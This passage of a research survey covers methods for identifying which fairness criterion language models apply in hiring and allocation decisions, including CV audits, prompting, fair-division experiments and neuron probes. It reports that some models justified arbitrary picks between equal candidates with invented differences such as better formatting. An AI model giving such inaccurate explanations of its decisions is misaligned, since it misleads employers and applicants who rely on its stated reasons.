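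That direct effect can differ from the gap in a real pool of applicants. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,884 CVs from US population statistics, so that education and experience varied with gender and race roughly as they do among real workers. They estimated how much of each effect on a model's scores came through qualifications, through names and addresses, or through neither. In six of 120 cases, the direct and indirect effects largely cancelled each other out. Such a model could show a clear gap on matched files and almost none in a real pool.

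### What each result means for the candidate rules

A zero gap is consistent with formal equality, and also with a single threshold if the model's estimates ignore group. It does not measure selection or error rates in a real pool. In the earlier worked example, the model that satisfied equalized odds could have ignored group and shown no gap on matched files, yet it selected 56 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B.

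An average gap of zero can also hide gaps that vary with the rest of the file. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy, et al., 2026) found minimal average discrimination against minority groups among freelancers, but evidence of productivity counted more for some groups than others. The evaluator should therefore calculate the gap separately for weak and strong files.

A non-zero gap rules out formal equality, provided the signal conveys nothing relevant except group. The gap doesn't show whether the model is equalizing selection rates or just favors one group.

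Corbett-Davies and Goel's comparison of men and women with the same COMPAS score showed that a single cut-off on accurate estimates can also produce a gap. Different base rates are enough to cause this. Suppose that in both groups, 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones pass a work test. With base rates of 60 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B, an applicant who passes has an 86 per cent chance of being qualified in group A and a 63 per cent chance in group B. A model with a cut-off of 70 per cent will accept the applicant from group A and reject the one from group B, although their files are otherwise identical. Its estimates are calibrated within each group, and it follows the single-threshold rule exactly.

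If the evaluator controls the base rates, the direction of the gap is a clue to which criterion the model applies. In this example, the single threshold favours the group with the higher base rate. Equalizing selection rates favours the other group, because fewer of its members pass the test. An evaluator could therefore use matched pairs while also varying the base rates stated in the prompt, as described earlier. This combination is an original design. The rules predict the following gaps.

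| Rule | Equal base rates | Higher in group A | Higher in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, using the stated base rates | None | Favours A | Favours B |
| Equal selection rates | None | Favours B | Favours A |
| Flat preference for B | Favours B | Favours B | Favours B |
| Formal equality | None | None | None |
| Equalized odds, with equally informative files | None | None | None |

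The last two rules produce the same results because the two groups' files are equally informative, so accepting everyone who passes the test already gives both groups the same error rates. To tell the rules apart, the evaluator would have to make one group's files less informative.

The three audits described below neither stated different base rates for the groups nor varied them. If such an audit finds a gap in favour of group B, the model might favour B regardless of base rates, might be compensating for a lower base rate that it assumes B has, or might assume that B has the higher base rate and apply the same threshold to both groups.

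### The audit of 14 models

Gao and colleagues ran one of the largest matched-pair audits of language models. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a phone interview. They also tested the effect of gender in 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs for each.

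The table shows six of the models. A positive gap favours white or male applicants.

| Model | Callback rate in race test | Race gap (points) | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
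| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names. None of the 13 later models did so to a statistically significant degree, and seven significantly favoured Black names even after a correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations and suggest that developers' efforts to align later models caused it.

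The finding about the later models is well supported, because they come from eight companies and their results mostly go in the same direction. The evidence for a reversal is much weaker, because it relies on a single model from 2023, which accepted 91 per cent of applicants. The explanation is also untested, since the researchers didn't compare versions of one model from before and after alignment training.

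GPT-5.4 mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7 per cent of them. Its race gap was near zero because these disagreements split almost evenly between the races, so the small gap isn't enough to show formal equality. Claude 3 Haiku was less consistent, rejecting the Black-named applicant in nearly one in five of the pairs where it accepted the white-named one. Without control pairs, the audit can't show whether race, particular names or randomness caused these changes. Callback rates also varied for other reasons. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 per cent of applicants in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test, a difference far larger than any group gap in the study.

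Gao and colleagues gave both groups the same qualifications and did not vary base rates, so they could not identify which criterion the models applied. In the earlier example with base rates of 60 and 30 per cent, equal selection rates required cut-offs of 60 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B. If the chances of being qualified were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the files, that rule would produce a gap of 30 points on matched pairs, ten times the largest race gap in the audit. The models' push towards equal selection rates, if any, was therefore far too weak to offset a difference in base rates that large, though they might behave differently if the prompt stated the difference.

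More recent models show small gaps in the same direction. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate loan, job and rental applications with explicit labels from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored between 0.9 and 1.6 points higher than white ones, and women between 0.4 and 0.7 points higher than men. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps when they added realistic detail to the hiring prompt, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

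Which group a model favours can depend on what the evaluator measures. GPT-4o mini favoured women for interviews, but in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), its salary estimates averaged $899 higher for the male version of a CV. Part of that difference came from the CVs' wording, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter.

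A model's preference between groups can also change with the job advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models recommended women less strongly for jobs with competitive titles and descriptions, and that cooperative language partly reversed the penalty. Differences like these help explain why matched-pair audits disagree. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) points out that past audits varied models, files, signals and measures at once.

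### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed nine models two CVs together and let them choose one or abstain, whereas a model in the audit by Gao and colleagues could accept both members of a pair. The researchers used language models to write a CV that met the requirements of each of 186 real job descriptions. They made better and worse versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications. To make equally qualified pairs, they reworded a copy of the CV and added different demographic signals to the two versions. Names were the signal in 2,224 of these pairs, and another 2,224 used explicit signals, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group.

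With equally qualified candidates, the right answer was to abstain. The table gives results for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate when there was one | Abstained when candidates were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
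| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Frequent abstention is good evidence of equal treatment only if the model also picks the better candidate when there is one. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on nearly all the equal pairs, but it also abstained on 26 per cent of the pairs in which one candidate was better. When models chose between equal candidates, their explanations sometimes cited a made-up difference, such as better formatting when the two CVs were formatted in much the same way.

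Names made little difference to who benefited from these unjustified choices. Averaged over the models, the rate was between 10 and 12 per cent for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. With explicit signals, it was 14 per cent for white men and 22 to 25 per cent for the other three groups. That gap may partly reflect the signals themselves, since a model might respond differently to an award for white men than to an award for Black women, regardless of how it rates the candidates.

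Castleman and colleagues then removed the option to abstain. Several models chose white men least often, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences. The pattern also varied by job, shrinking or reversing for a sales position that required German. But when one candidate was better qualified, the models' mistakes favoured each group at similar rates, which suggests that group membership mostly acted as a tie-breaker.

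The study varied how qualified individual candidates were, but not the groups' base rates. When a model must choose between equally qualified candidates, formal equality, demographic parity and equal opportunity all require an even split between groups, so the results can't distinguish between these criteria. The option to abstain is useful because a model that picks between equals at random will select both groups equally often, and only its failure to abstain reveals that the choices are arbitrary.

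### Side by side or one at a time

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, tested 20 models on 24 kinds of choice between two people, such as whom to promote or whom to lay off. The two people had different documents, and each pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time. A model that based its choices only on the documents would pick the person with the same document both times, and so would choose a woman exactly half the time.

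When selection was good for the person, the models chose women in 56.4 per cent of 23,983 decisions, so in at least about 13 per cent of the document pairs, the woman was chosen whichever document she had. The figure fell to 54.1 per cent when Rozado removed the explicit gender field but kept the names. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as gender, since the models chose the first one listed 57.2 per cent of the time. Differences by ethnicity were extremely small and disappeared without the explicit ethnicity field.

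In unfavourable decisions, such as layoffs and evictions, the models picked men only 51.3 per cent of the time. If they had favoured women equally in every kind of decision, they would have picked men more often. The preference therefore depended on the kind of decision, but the study doesn't show whether a consistent principle explains this.

Rozado wanted to learn whether models favour treating individuals alike or equalizing outcomes between groups. This design can't show which, because men and women have the same set of documents and so the same base rate. Both principles therefore require an even split, and a preference for women violates both. Separating them would require groups with different base rates or the changed-pool test described earlier.

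Rozado's own tests were all side-by-side comparisons. His report cites an earlier study in which models preferred women's CVs in direct comparisons but came closer to parity when they rated each CV alone. This difference would be expected if, for example, a model added two points out of 100 to every woman's score. It would always choose a woman over an equally qualified man. But if it judged each CV alone against a cut-off of 70, the bonus would change the decision only for women whose CVs deserved between 68 and 70. An employer who uses the model to screen out weak applicants may hardly notice such a bonus, but it could decide every close contest between two finalists.

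## Asking the model and offering it choices

The tests so far infer a rule from a model's decisions about people. An evaluator can also ask the model directly what it considers fair, or offer it finished outcomes and see which it chooses. These methods take little effort, but how the evaluator frames the question can determine the answer.

### Open questions

*Few-Shot Fairness* (Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) describes two short conversations with GPT-5. The first was about stop-and-frisk, a policy that lets American police stop and search people they suspect of carrying weapons. GPT-5 wrote that in 2011 about 53 per cent of stops in New York involved Black people, who made up around 23 per cent of the population. When the researchers asked what percentage would be fair, it answered 23 per cent. That figure satisfies demographic parity, because police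 who stop each group in proportion to its numbers stop the same share of every group.

In the second conversation, which was about recruitment, GPT-5 answered that a process is fair if protected attributes such as gender or race have no causal influence on the decision, "either directly or through proxy variables". This criterion is stricter than formal equality, which forbids only direct influence.

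GPT-5 may defensibly favour different principles for policing and hiring, but the two questions also differed in wording. The policing question asked for a percentage, so only a statement about rates could answer it, and the model had just listed the population shares. The recruitment question asked about a process. To separate the effect of topic from that of wording, an evaluator would have to ask both kinds of question about both topics, for instance by also asking what percentage of new hires should be women and what makes a police stop fair.

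Answers to open questions are also too vague to distinguish the criteria. A recommendation to judge people "on merit" could mean a single threshold, formal equality or equal opportunity. The evaluator should follow up with numbers, such as 60 qualified applicants in one group and 30 in the other, and ask what a fair shortlist would look like.

### Instructions to follow a criterion

Chhikara and colleagues' main experiment tested whether models can follow a fairness criterion stated in the prompt. Mistral Small, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini predicted who earned more than $50,000, which defendants would reoffend, and which applicants a law school admitted. Each prompt named one of four group criteria and showed 12 people at once, so that both groups were represented. The researchers ran every batch in five orders and took the majority answer. A batch passed if the groups' selection rates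 differed by no more than 0.2, and the score is the share of batches that passed.

| Criterion in the prompt | Score without examples | Score with examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Demographic parity | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Equalized odds | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Equal accuracy | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Naming a criterion raised the score in all 72 comparisons. Chhikara and colleagues concluded that models can adjust their predictions to the criterion they are given, and that they follow demographic parity most consistently.

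The data support only the weaker conclusion that the models responded to the instructions. The researchers scored every group criterion by selection rates alone, so they never checked whether the equal-opportunity prompt made true positive rates more equal. Each batch contained three people from every combination of group and outcome. This made base rates equal across groups, so a model that met equalized odds would also have met demographic parity. In the "equalized odds" prompt, the researchers asked only for equal false positive rates.

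The scores are little evidence that the models distinguished the criteria. Without examples, the demographic parity prompt scored lowest on what was in effect a test of demographic parity. With examples it scored highest, but the researchers had relabelled some of the examples so that both groups had the same share of positive answers. The examples therefore demonstrated demographic parity whichever group criterion was in the prompt.

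Guessing would have earned a similar score. With six people from each group in a batch, a gap of 0.2 or less means that the numbers selected differ by at most one. Tossing a coin for each person would pass 61 per cent of batches. Without examples, accuracy fell from 68 per cent to about 58, closer to the 50 per cent expected from a coin. Mistral had the best score on the income task, 0.79, but its accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision with the true positive rate) imply that it predicted a high income for only about one person in nine, although half of them had one. A model that selects so few people will select nearly equal numbers from each group.

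The results for individual criteria are clearer. Each prompt showed two copies of one person, identical except for sex or race. Without a fairness instruction, the models predicted different incomes for the two copies 38 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to treat people with the same features alike, this fell to about 1 per cent. So the models can follow formal equality when they see both copies side by side, but on this task they often don't do so by default. This may not be a fault, because accurate income estimates for two people with otherwise identical files can still differ by sex.

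Instructions about group rates should work less well when the model sees one case at a time. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on online comments and found that its false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments about Muslims as for comments about Christians. According to Chhikara and colleagues, that study found that instructions did little to close such gaps.

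Instructions could still help identify a model's default rule. In a design proposed here, the evaluator could run one pool of applicants with unequal base rates several times, first with no criterion in the prompt and then with each criterion in turn. If the demographic parity prompt changes almost no decisions and the others change many, the model was probably already applying something close to demographic parity. The same runs would show whether the model can satisfy each criterion at all. If it can't equalize true positive rates when asked, its failure to equalize them by default is only weak evidence about its preferences.

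### Judging finished allocations

Another approach is to show the model an outcome and ask whether it is fair. The most careful experiments of this kind come from fair division, the study of how to share goods among people who value them differently. Fair division's criteria concern individuals, so these experiments can't show whether a model applies group criteria such as demographic parity or equalized odds, but they do show how much the method of asking matters.

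An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of goods. It is proportional if each of the n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, by that person's own valuation. Write v_i for person i's valuation, A_i for the bundle that person gets and M for all the goods. Then the two conditions are:

Envy-freeness: v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_h) for every pair of people i and h

Proportionality: v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(M)/n for every person i

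If every good goes to someone and a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its goods, envy-freeness implies proportionality. A person who values their own bundle at least as much as each of the others must value it at least as much as the average bundle, which is worth 1/n of the total when there are n people.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the position of one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73 to them. This is a proportional share because it is more than a quarter of the total, $59. But the pirate would envy another who got the stone bust, the diamond and the radio, which the first pirate values at $101.

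The researchers built each allocation to satisfy one criterion and kept the criteria from overlapping, so that a "yes" would be informative. Besides envy-freeness and proportionality, they used three weaker criteria. One of these, envy-freeness up to one good, allows envy if removing a single item from the envied bundle would eliminate it. They also included very small and very large bundles. Seven models and 150 people answered the same questions in the same order, and each model gave about 1,500 answers.

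The models ranked the criteria much as people did but were less likely to accept allocations that met only a weaker criterion. People accepted these allocations about half the time, while the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did. Those models accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did. Across all questions, a model's answer matched the corresponding person's 55 to 67 per cent of the time, with the newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, at 61 per cent.

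The question's wording and the information in it also changed the answers. Some prompts asked whether the share was acceptable, and others asked whether the pirate would like to keep it or swap it. The researchers counted a choice to keep it as a judgment that it was fair. The table gives the percentage of shares judged fair.

| | Sees own bundle only | Sees all bundles | "Is it acceptable?" | "Keep or swap?" |
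|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77 | 73 | 58 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 19 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

People and most models judged fewer shares fair when they could swap. DeepSeek-R1 judged more shares fair, and the judgments of the two models in the last rows barely changed.

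A model can change its fairness criterion while its acceptance rate stays the same. Han and colleagues had a separate language model read the written reasoning of three models and label the criterion in each answer. A second labelling model agreed well with the first. When the pirate saw only its own bundle, the reasoning relied on proportionality in at least 75 per cent of cases, which was almost inevitable because nobody can check for envy without seeing the other bundles. When all bundles were visible and the allocation was not envy-free, 65 to 97 per cent of answers about whether to swap considered only the pirate's own gain. When asked whether the share was acceptable, the models used proportionality or envy-freeness, depending on whether they also knew how the other pirates valued things. When the allocation was envy-free, the models appealed to envy-freeness whichever question they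 were asked.

Han and colleagues conclude that the criterion depends mostly on what the model is asked to decide. For swaps this is partly built in, since an offer to trade invites one to think about one's own gain, and a selfish pirate can keep a good bundle without judging the division fair. Even so, a model might use one criterion when a recruiter asks "Is this shortlist acceptable?" and another for "Which of these shortlists would you use?", so the audit should use the question that the recruiter will ask. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its choices, because a model can write down a criterion that did not determine its answer.

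### Making an allocation and choosing one

A model may also prefer outcomes that it doesn't produce. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) had four models act as outside planners instead of participants. They added a third criterion, equitability, which minimizes the gap in happiness between the happiest and least happy person. They designed a small problem with two people and three goods to separate the criteria. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

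| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 and 40 | No envy |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | Perfect equality |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The best result for the worse-off person |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | The highest total |

The first two options leave one good unused, and the second option also makes the first person envy the other. Anyone who picks perfect equality therefore gives up a lot.

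The researchers ran each model 100 times on ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007. On one problem, the perfectly equal allocation was the most common human answer, at 33 per cent. GPT-4o produced it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. The researchers then listed the five most popular human answers and asked the models to pick the fairest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the equal allocation more than 80 per cent of the time. Llama and Gemini hardly ever chose it, on this problem or any other for which they were given a list of answers.

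So the same model can appear to ignore equality when it makes an allocation and strongly favour it when it chooses one. The models' explanations suggest that this is because they often assigned goods one by one to whoever valued them most, which can produce envy-free or high-value allocations but rarely equal ones. Finding an equal allocation takes a deliberate search, and the models also made errors in comparing values. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models that they cared about equality, GPT-4o still produced equal allocations only about 17 per cent of the time, and the others did worse. Current models are better at this kind of calculation, so the gap between making and choosing allocations may have narrowed.

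This is a reason for an audit to use both formats. If a model builds a shortlist with unequal true positive rates but picks one with equal rates from a menu, it may favour equal opportunity without being able to achieve it. The employer will get the shortlists the model builds, so those should determine the audit's verdict.

### Equal treatment or different treatment

Some studies test more broadly whether a model equates fairness with treating people the same. *EVENS* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes equality, which ignores traits such as race and sex, from equity, which compensates people for disadvantages connected with those traits. Legal experts took 33 scenarios from court cases and news reports, covering 11 protected traits, and the researchers turned them into 333 questions about whether an arrangement between two people was fair.

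GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Kimi accepted equality as fair significantly more often than equity. GLM-4-Flash accepted both at similar rates, but it also accepted biased arrangements, so it may have tended to say yes to everything. The answers changed when the researchers added laws or company policies to the prompt. Rules that favoured equity made GPT-4o accept equity more often, but laws that required equality made GPT-4o, Llama and Kimi accept equality less often. Chen and colleagues suspect that mentions of reverse discrimination in those laws made the models less likely to judge identical treatment fair. An evaluator should therefore include the employer's policies in the prompt if the deployed model will receive them.

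EVENS can't identify a group criterion. A model whose answers favour equity might be applying equal selection rates, equal true positive rates or a fixed bonus for one group, and questions about two people don't distinguish these. The study also counted "uncertain" as acceptance for both equality and equity, which makes the two harder to compare for a model that often answers "uncertain".

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) uses a larger benchmark to test whether models can tell when different treatment is appropriate. It has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight scenarios. Half the questions in each scenario call for distinguishing between groups, and half call for treating them alike. Four scenarios are about facts, including American law. One question describes a clothing shop that bans headwear and asks which item it could refuse to let a job applicant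 wear. The law requires employers to accommodate religious practice within reason, so the shop may refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab. The other four scenarios involve value judgments, such as whether an occupation should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans.

The benchmark produces two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first kind of question on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness guards against seeing differences everywhere:

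contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was warranted)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 700 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 300 of the other 1,000. Both scores are then 0.7. Random answers would give one third on each.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks, which reward treating groups alike, but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts telling a model to avoid bias almost always lowered difference awareness, sometimes by reversing correct answers. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation then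 answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions lowered contextual awareness.

This is the most direct evidence on how models choose between formal equality and context-dependent treatment. It suggests that a general instruction to be unbiased pushes models towards formal equality even where the law requires something else, so an employer who adds one to a hiring prompt may be choosing a criterion without realizing it. Results on the four value-based scenarios need more caution, because Wang and colleagues decided which answers were right, and a low score may reflect different values. The questions are also about groups in general, so a model might answer correctly that a hijab needs accommodating and still mark down an applicant who wears one. Researchers have since used the benchmark to look for the neurons involved, as the next section describes.

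### Recovering a rule from comparisons

An evaluator can also ask the model to choose between finished shortlists, each satisfying one criterion, but the shortlists differ in other ways too. In the worked example with 60 and 30 qualified applicants, the shortlist for equalized odds had 40 mistakes, counting qualified people left out and unqualified people let in. The one for demographic parity had 46, and the one for predictive parity had 39. A model that only minimized mistakes would choose the predictive parity shortlist, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it favoured that criterion.

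Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, developed a method that separates the two concerns. The evaluator shows a chooser pairs of error profiles, meaning the error rates that a procedure has in each group, and asks which is better. From enough answers, the method works out how much the chooser cares about each kind of error and about each gap between groups. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, it assumes that the chooser prefers whichever profile has the lower cost:

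cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ FPR + a₂ FNR) + λ × (b₁ |FPR_A − FPR_B| + b₂ |FNR_A − FNR_B|)

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the procedure rejects. The weights a₁ and a₂ set how much each error counts overall, b₁ and b₂ set how much each gap counts, and λ sets the trade-off between errors and gaps. If λ = 0, only errors affect the choice. If λ is positive, the chooser favors equal opportunity when b₁ = 0 and equalized odds when both b weights are positive.

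The method finds the weights in stages, using profiles that remove parts of the formula. It starts with profiles that have the same error rates in both groups, so the gaps are zero and the answers depend only on a₁ and a₂. Next, it fixes one group at the rates of a trivial procedure, such as accepting everybody, and varies the other group's rates. The evaluator then knows in advance which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values no longer matter and the evaluator can work out b₁ and b₂ from the answers.

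That leaves λ, which a binary search can find. A simplified example with a single kind of error shows how. Procedure X misses 30 per cent of qualified people in both groups. Procedure Y misses only 20 per cent on average, but its rates for the two groups are g points apart. The evaluator starts with g somewhere between 0 and 40 and asks about the middle:

1. At g = 20 the model prefers X, so it will tolerate only a smaller gap.
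2. At g = 10 it prefers Y, so the switching point lies between 10 and 20.
3. Each further question halves the remaining interval, and after six questions it is less than one point wide.

If the model switches at g = 15, the two costs are equal there, so 30(1 − λ) = 20(1 − λ) + 15λ, which gives λ = 0.4. Hiranandani and colleagues search over λ itself by calculating the best profile for each of several guesses and asking which one the chooser prefers. The chooser's satisfaction rises steadily as the guess approaches the true value from either side, so each round of comparisons can discard half of the remaining range.

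The procedure takes several hundred comparisons when there are two groups and the decisions are yes-or-no. That many would exhaust most people but is easy to run with a language model. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of weights, and small errors in the answers provably lead only to limited errors in the result.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the chooser applies one fixed cost formula of this form throughout and answers wrongly only when two profiles have nearly the same cost. Language models can break this assumption in several ways. For instance, they may favour whichever option comes first, which could produce wrong answers even when one profile is much better. The method would still return a set of weights, because it has no output for the case where no stable rule exists. An evaluator should show each pair in both orders, then check whether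 the recovered weights predict the model's answers to new comparisons.

The formula also cannot represent demographic parity or predictive parity, two of the main candidates, when base rates differ. Selection rates and predictive values depend on base rates as well as error rates, so no choice of weights can capture them. If a model's choices favored equal selection rates, the resulting weights would misdescribe those choices. An evaluator would have to add terms for gaps in selection rates and predictive values, and the proofs would not necessarily hold for the new formula.

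Hiranandani and colleagues tested their method only on simulated choosers with known weights, which it recovered closely. No trial on a language model appears to have been published. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) warn in *EARN Fairness* that when people's criteria are inferred from their choice of model, they don't see the criteria, so their choices may not match what they think is fair. Luo and colleagues instead explained the criteria to 18 people and asked them to rank their favourites. A language model, by contrast, has probably read about equalized odds, and a table of error rates by group may prompt it to give the textbook answer, which a stack of CVs would not do.

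### Whether stated principles match decisions

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are its choices in concrete situations. Most of the methods above measure something close to stated preferences, but an employer needs to know about revealed ones.

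A model's stated principles can conflict even with one another. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translated models' moral answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions. In one set of answers, a model treated equitable distribution as an unconditional obligation and then called the opposing policy permissible. The paper found inconsistencies in a Llama model's answers on fairness versus efficiency, while the GPT model it tested was inconsistent on other subjects. An evaluator who asks only once may get whichever principle the question's wording brings out.

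*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) compares six models' direct answers with their behaviour in simulations. In the direct test, a model read that someone had decided to leave home before a possible flood and had to pick the person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as an option. In the simulation, the same model invented 100 people of each gender and decided whether each one would leave. Both tests also covered race and politics, and three other decisions. Nearly every simulation showed a significant difference between groups. Newer models showed less bias in their direct answers but larger group differences in the simulations.

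This shows that a model that answers a direct question without bias may still show bias in another task. It is weaker evidence of a double standard in selection, because the models were imagining how people would act, and real groups do sometimes differ in how they act. Li, Shirado and Das found that the simulated differences mostly ran in the same direction as the real ones but were much larger. A model could exaggerate the differences between groups in a story and still judge applicants from those groups by the same standard.

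In one hiring case, a model's stated principle and its decisions seem to agree. In the study by Chhikara and colleagues, GPT-5 answered that race and gender should have no causal influence on recruitment. In the tests by Castleman and colleagues, GPT-5 almost always declined to choose between equally qualified candidates. Those tests can't distinguish formal equality from demographic parity or equal opportunity. They also did not examine influence through proxies, so the agreement covers only half of the stated principle.

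None of these studies asked a model which group fairness criterion it favours and then had it select applicants from groups with different base rates. An evaluator could do this with the methods already described, by asking the open-ended question in several wordings and then having the model select from such groups in a fresh conversation. The evaluator could also repeat the selection with the model's stated principle in the prompt. If that changes many more decisions than rerunning the original prompt does, the model was probably not applying the principle before.

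## Looking for the rule inside the model

An evaluator can also look for the rule in the model's internal computation. This requires either the developer's cooperation or an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that define it. As a model processes a prompt, each of its internal units, called neurons, outputs a number known as its activation. Three findings about activations would count as evidence of a rule, each stronger than the one before:

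- The evaluator can read the relevant information, such as an applicant's group, from the activations.
- The information changes when the rule changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same.
- Altering the information alters the model's decisions.

Researchers read information out of a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. They compare the activations for the same file under two instructions to see what changes with the rule. They test the effect on decisions by switching neurons off (ablation), adding a chosen pattern to the activations (steering) or overwriting part of the activations. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) combines probes with interventions on individual neurons to study how models handle cues of race and ethnicity.

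### Why a successful probe proves little

A probe can find information that a model's answers don't reveal. In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained probes on harmless comparisons, such as which of two emotions is more positive, and then applied them to countries, religions and political views. Mistral 7B declined to compare these, but the probe's readings favoured Europe over Africa. That alone doesn't show Mistral would treat a European applicant better, because a model can hold information it never uses, such as information left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

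Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how large this problem can be. They used a probe that detects whether Gemma 2 9B is processing a true statement, and split the model's activations into thousands of simpler patterns called features. Of the 100 features that most influenced the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most influenced the model's answer. Ablating features that influenced both changed 13 to 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that influenced only the probe changed 6 per cent, and ablating random features changed 1 per cent.

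A model may also use a fairness criterion that a probe fails to detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects and found places where altering the activations changed the count, even though probes could recover little information about the count there.

In a fairness audit, a probe for group membership is especially uninformative. The name on a CV often reveals the applicant's group, so the probe will probably succeed whether the model ignores the group, sets a separate cut-off for each group or prefers one of them.

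### Searching for formal equality

The closest published attempt to find a fairness principle inside language models appears to be an October 2026 study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. It uses the value-based questions of the difference-awareness benchmark described earlier, on which models often fail to treat groups differently when they should. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models can recognise these cases but fall back on formal equality because it is simpler. They looked for the two principles as follows:

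1. Ask a question and insert a label into the conversation, as if the model had already chosen it. The label is "difference" for treating the groups differently or "liberty" for treating them alike, after two principles of the philosopher John Rawls.
2. Record each neuron's activation just before the model answers.
3. Repeat with the opposite label and subtract, which gives each neuron's shift: Δa = a(question, correct label) − a(question, opposite label).
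4. In each layer of the model, take the 100 neurons with the largest shifts in each direction. Those more active under "difference" form the difference set, and those more active under "liberty" form the formal-equality set.
5. Ablate the set that matches the correct label, and see whether the answers get worse.

The ablations covered seven open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and used questions about affirmative action. The table gives the average share of correct answers, calculated from the paper's results.

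| Condition | Different treatment is right | Equal treatment is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 86% | 60% |
| Correct label, random neurons off | 84% | 59% |
| Correct label, matching set off | 72% | 39% |
| Opposite label | 56% | 17% |

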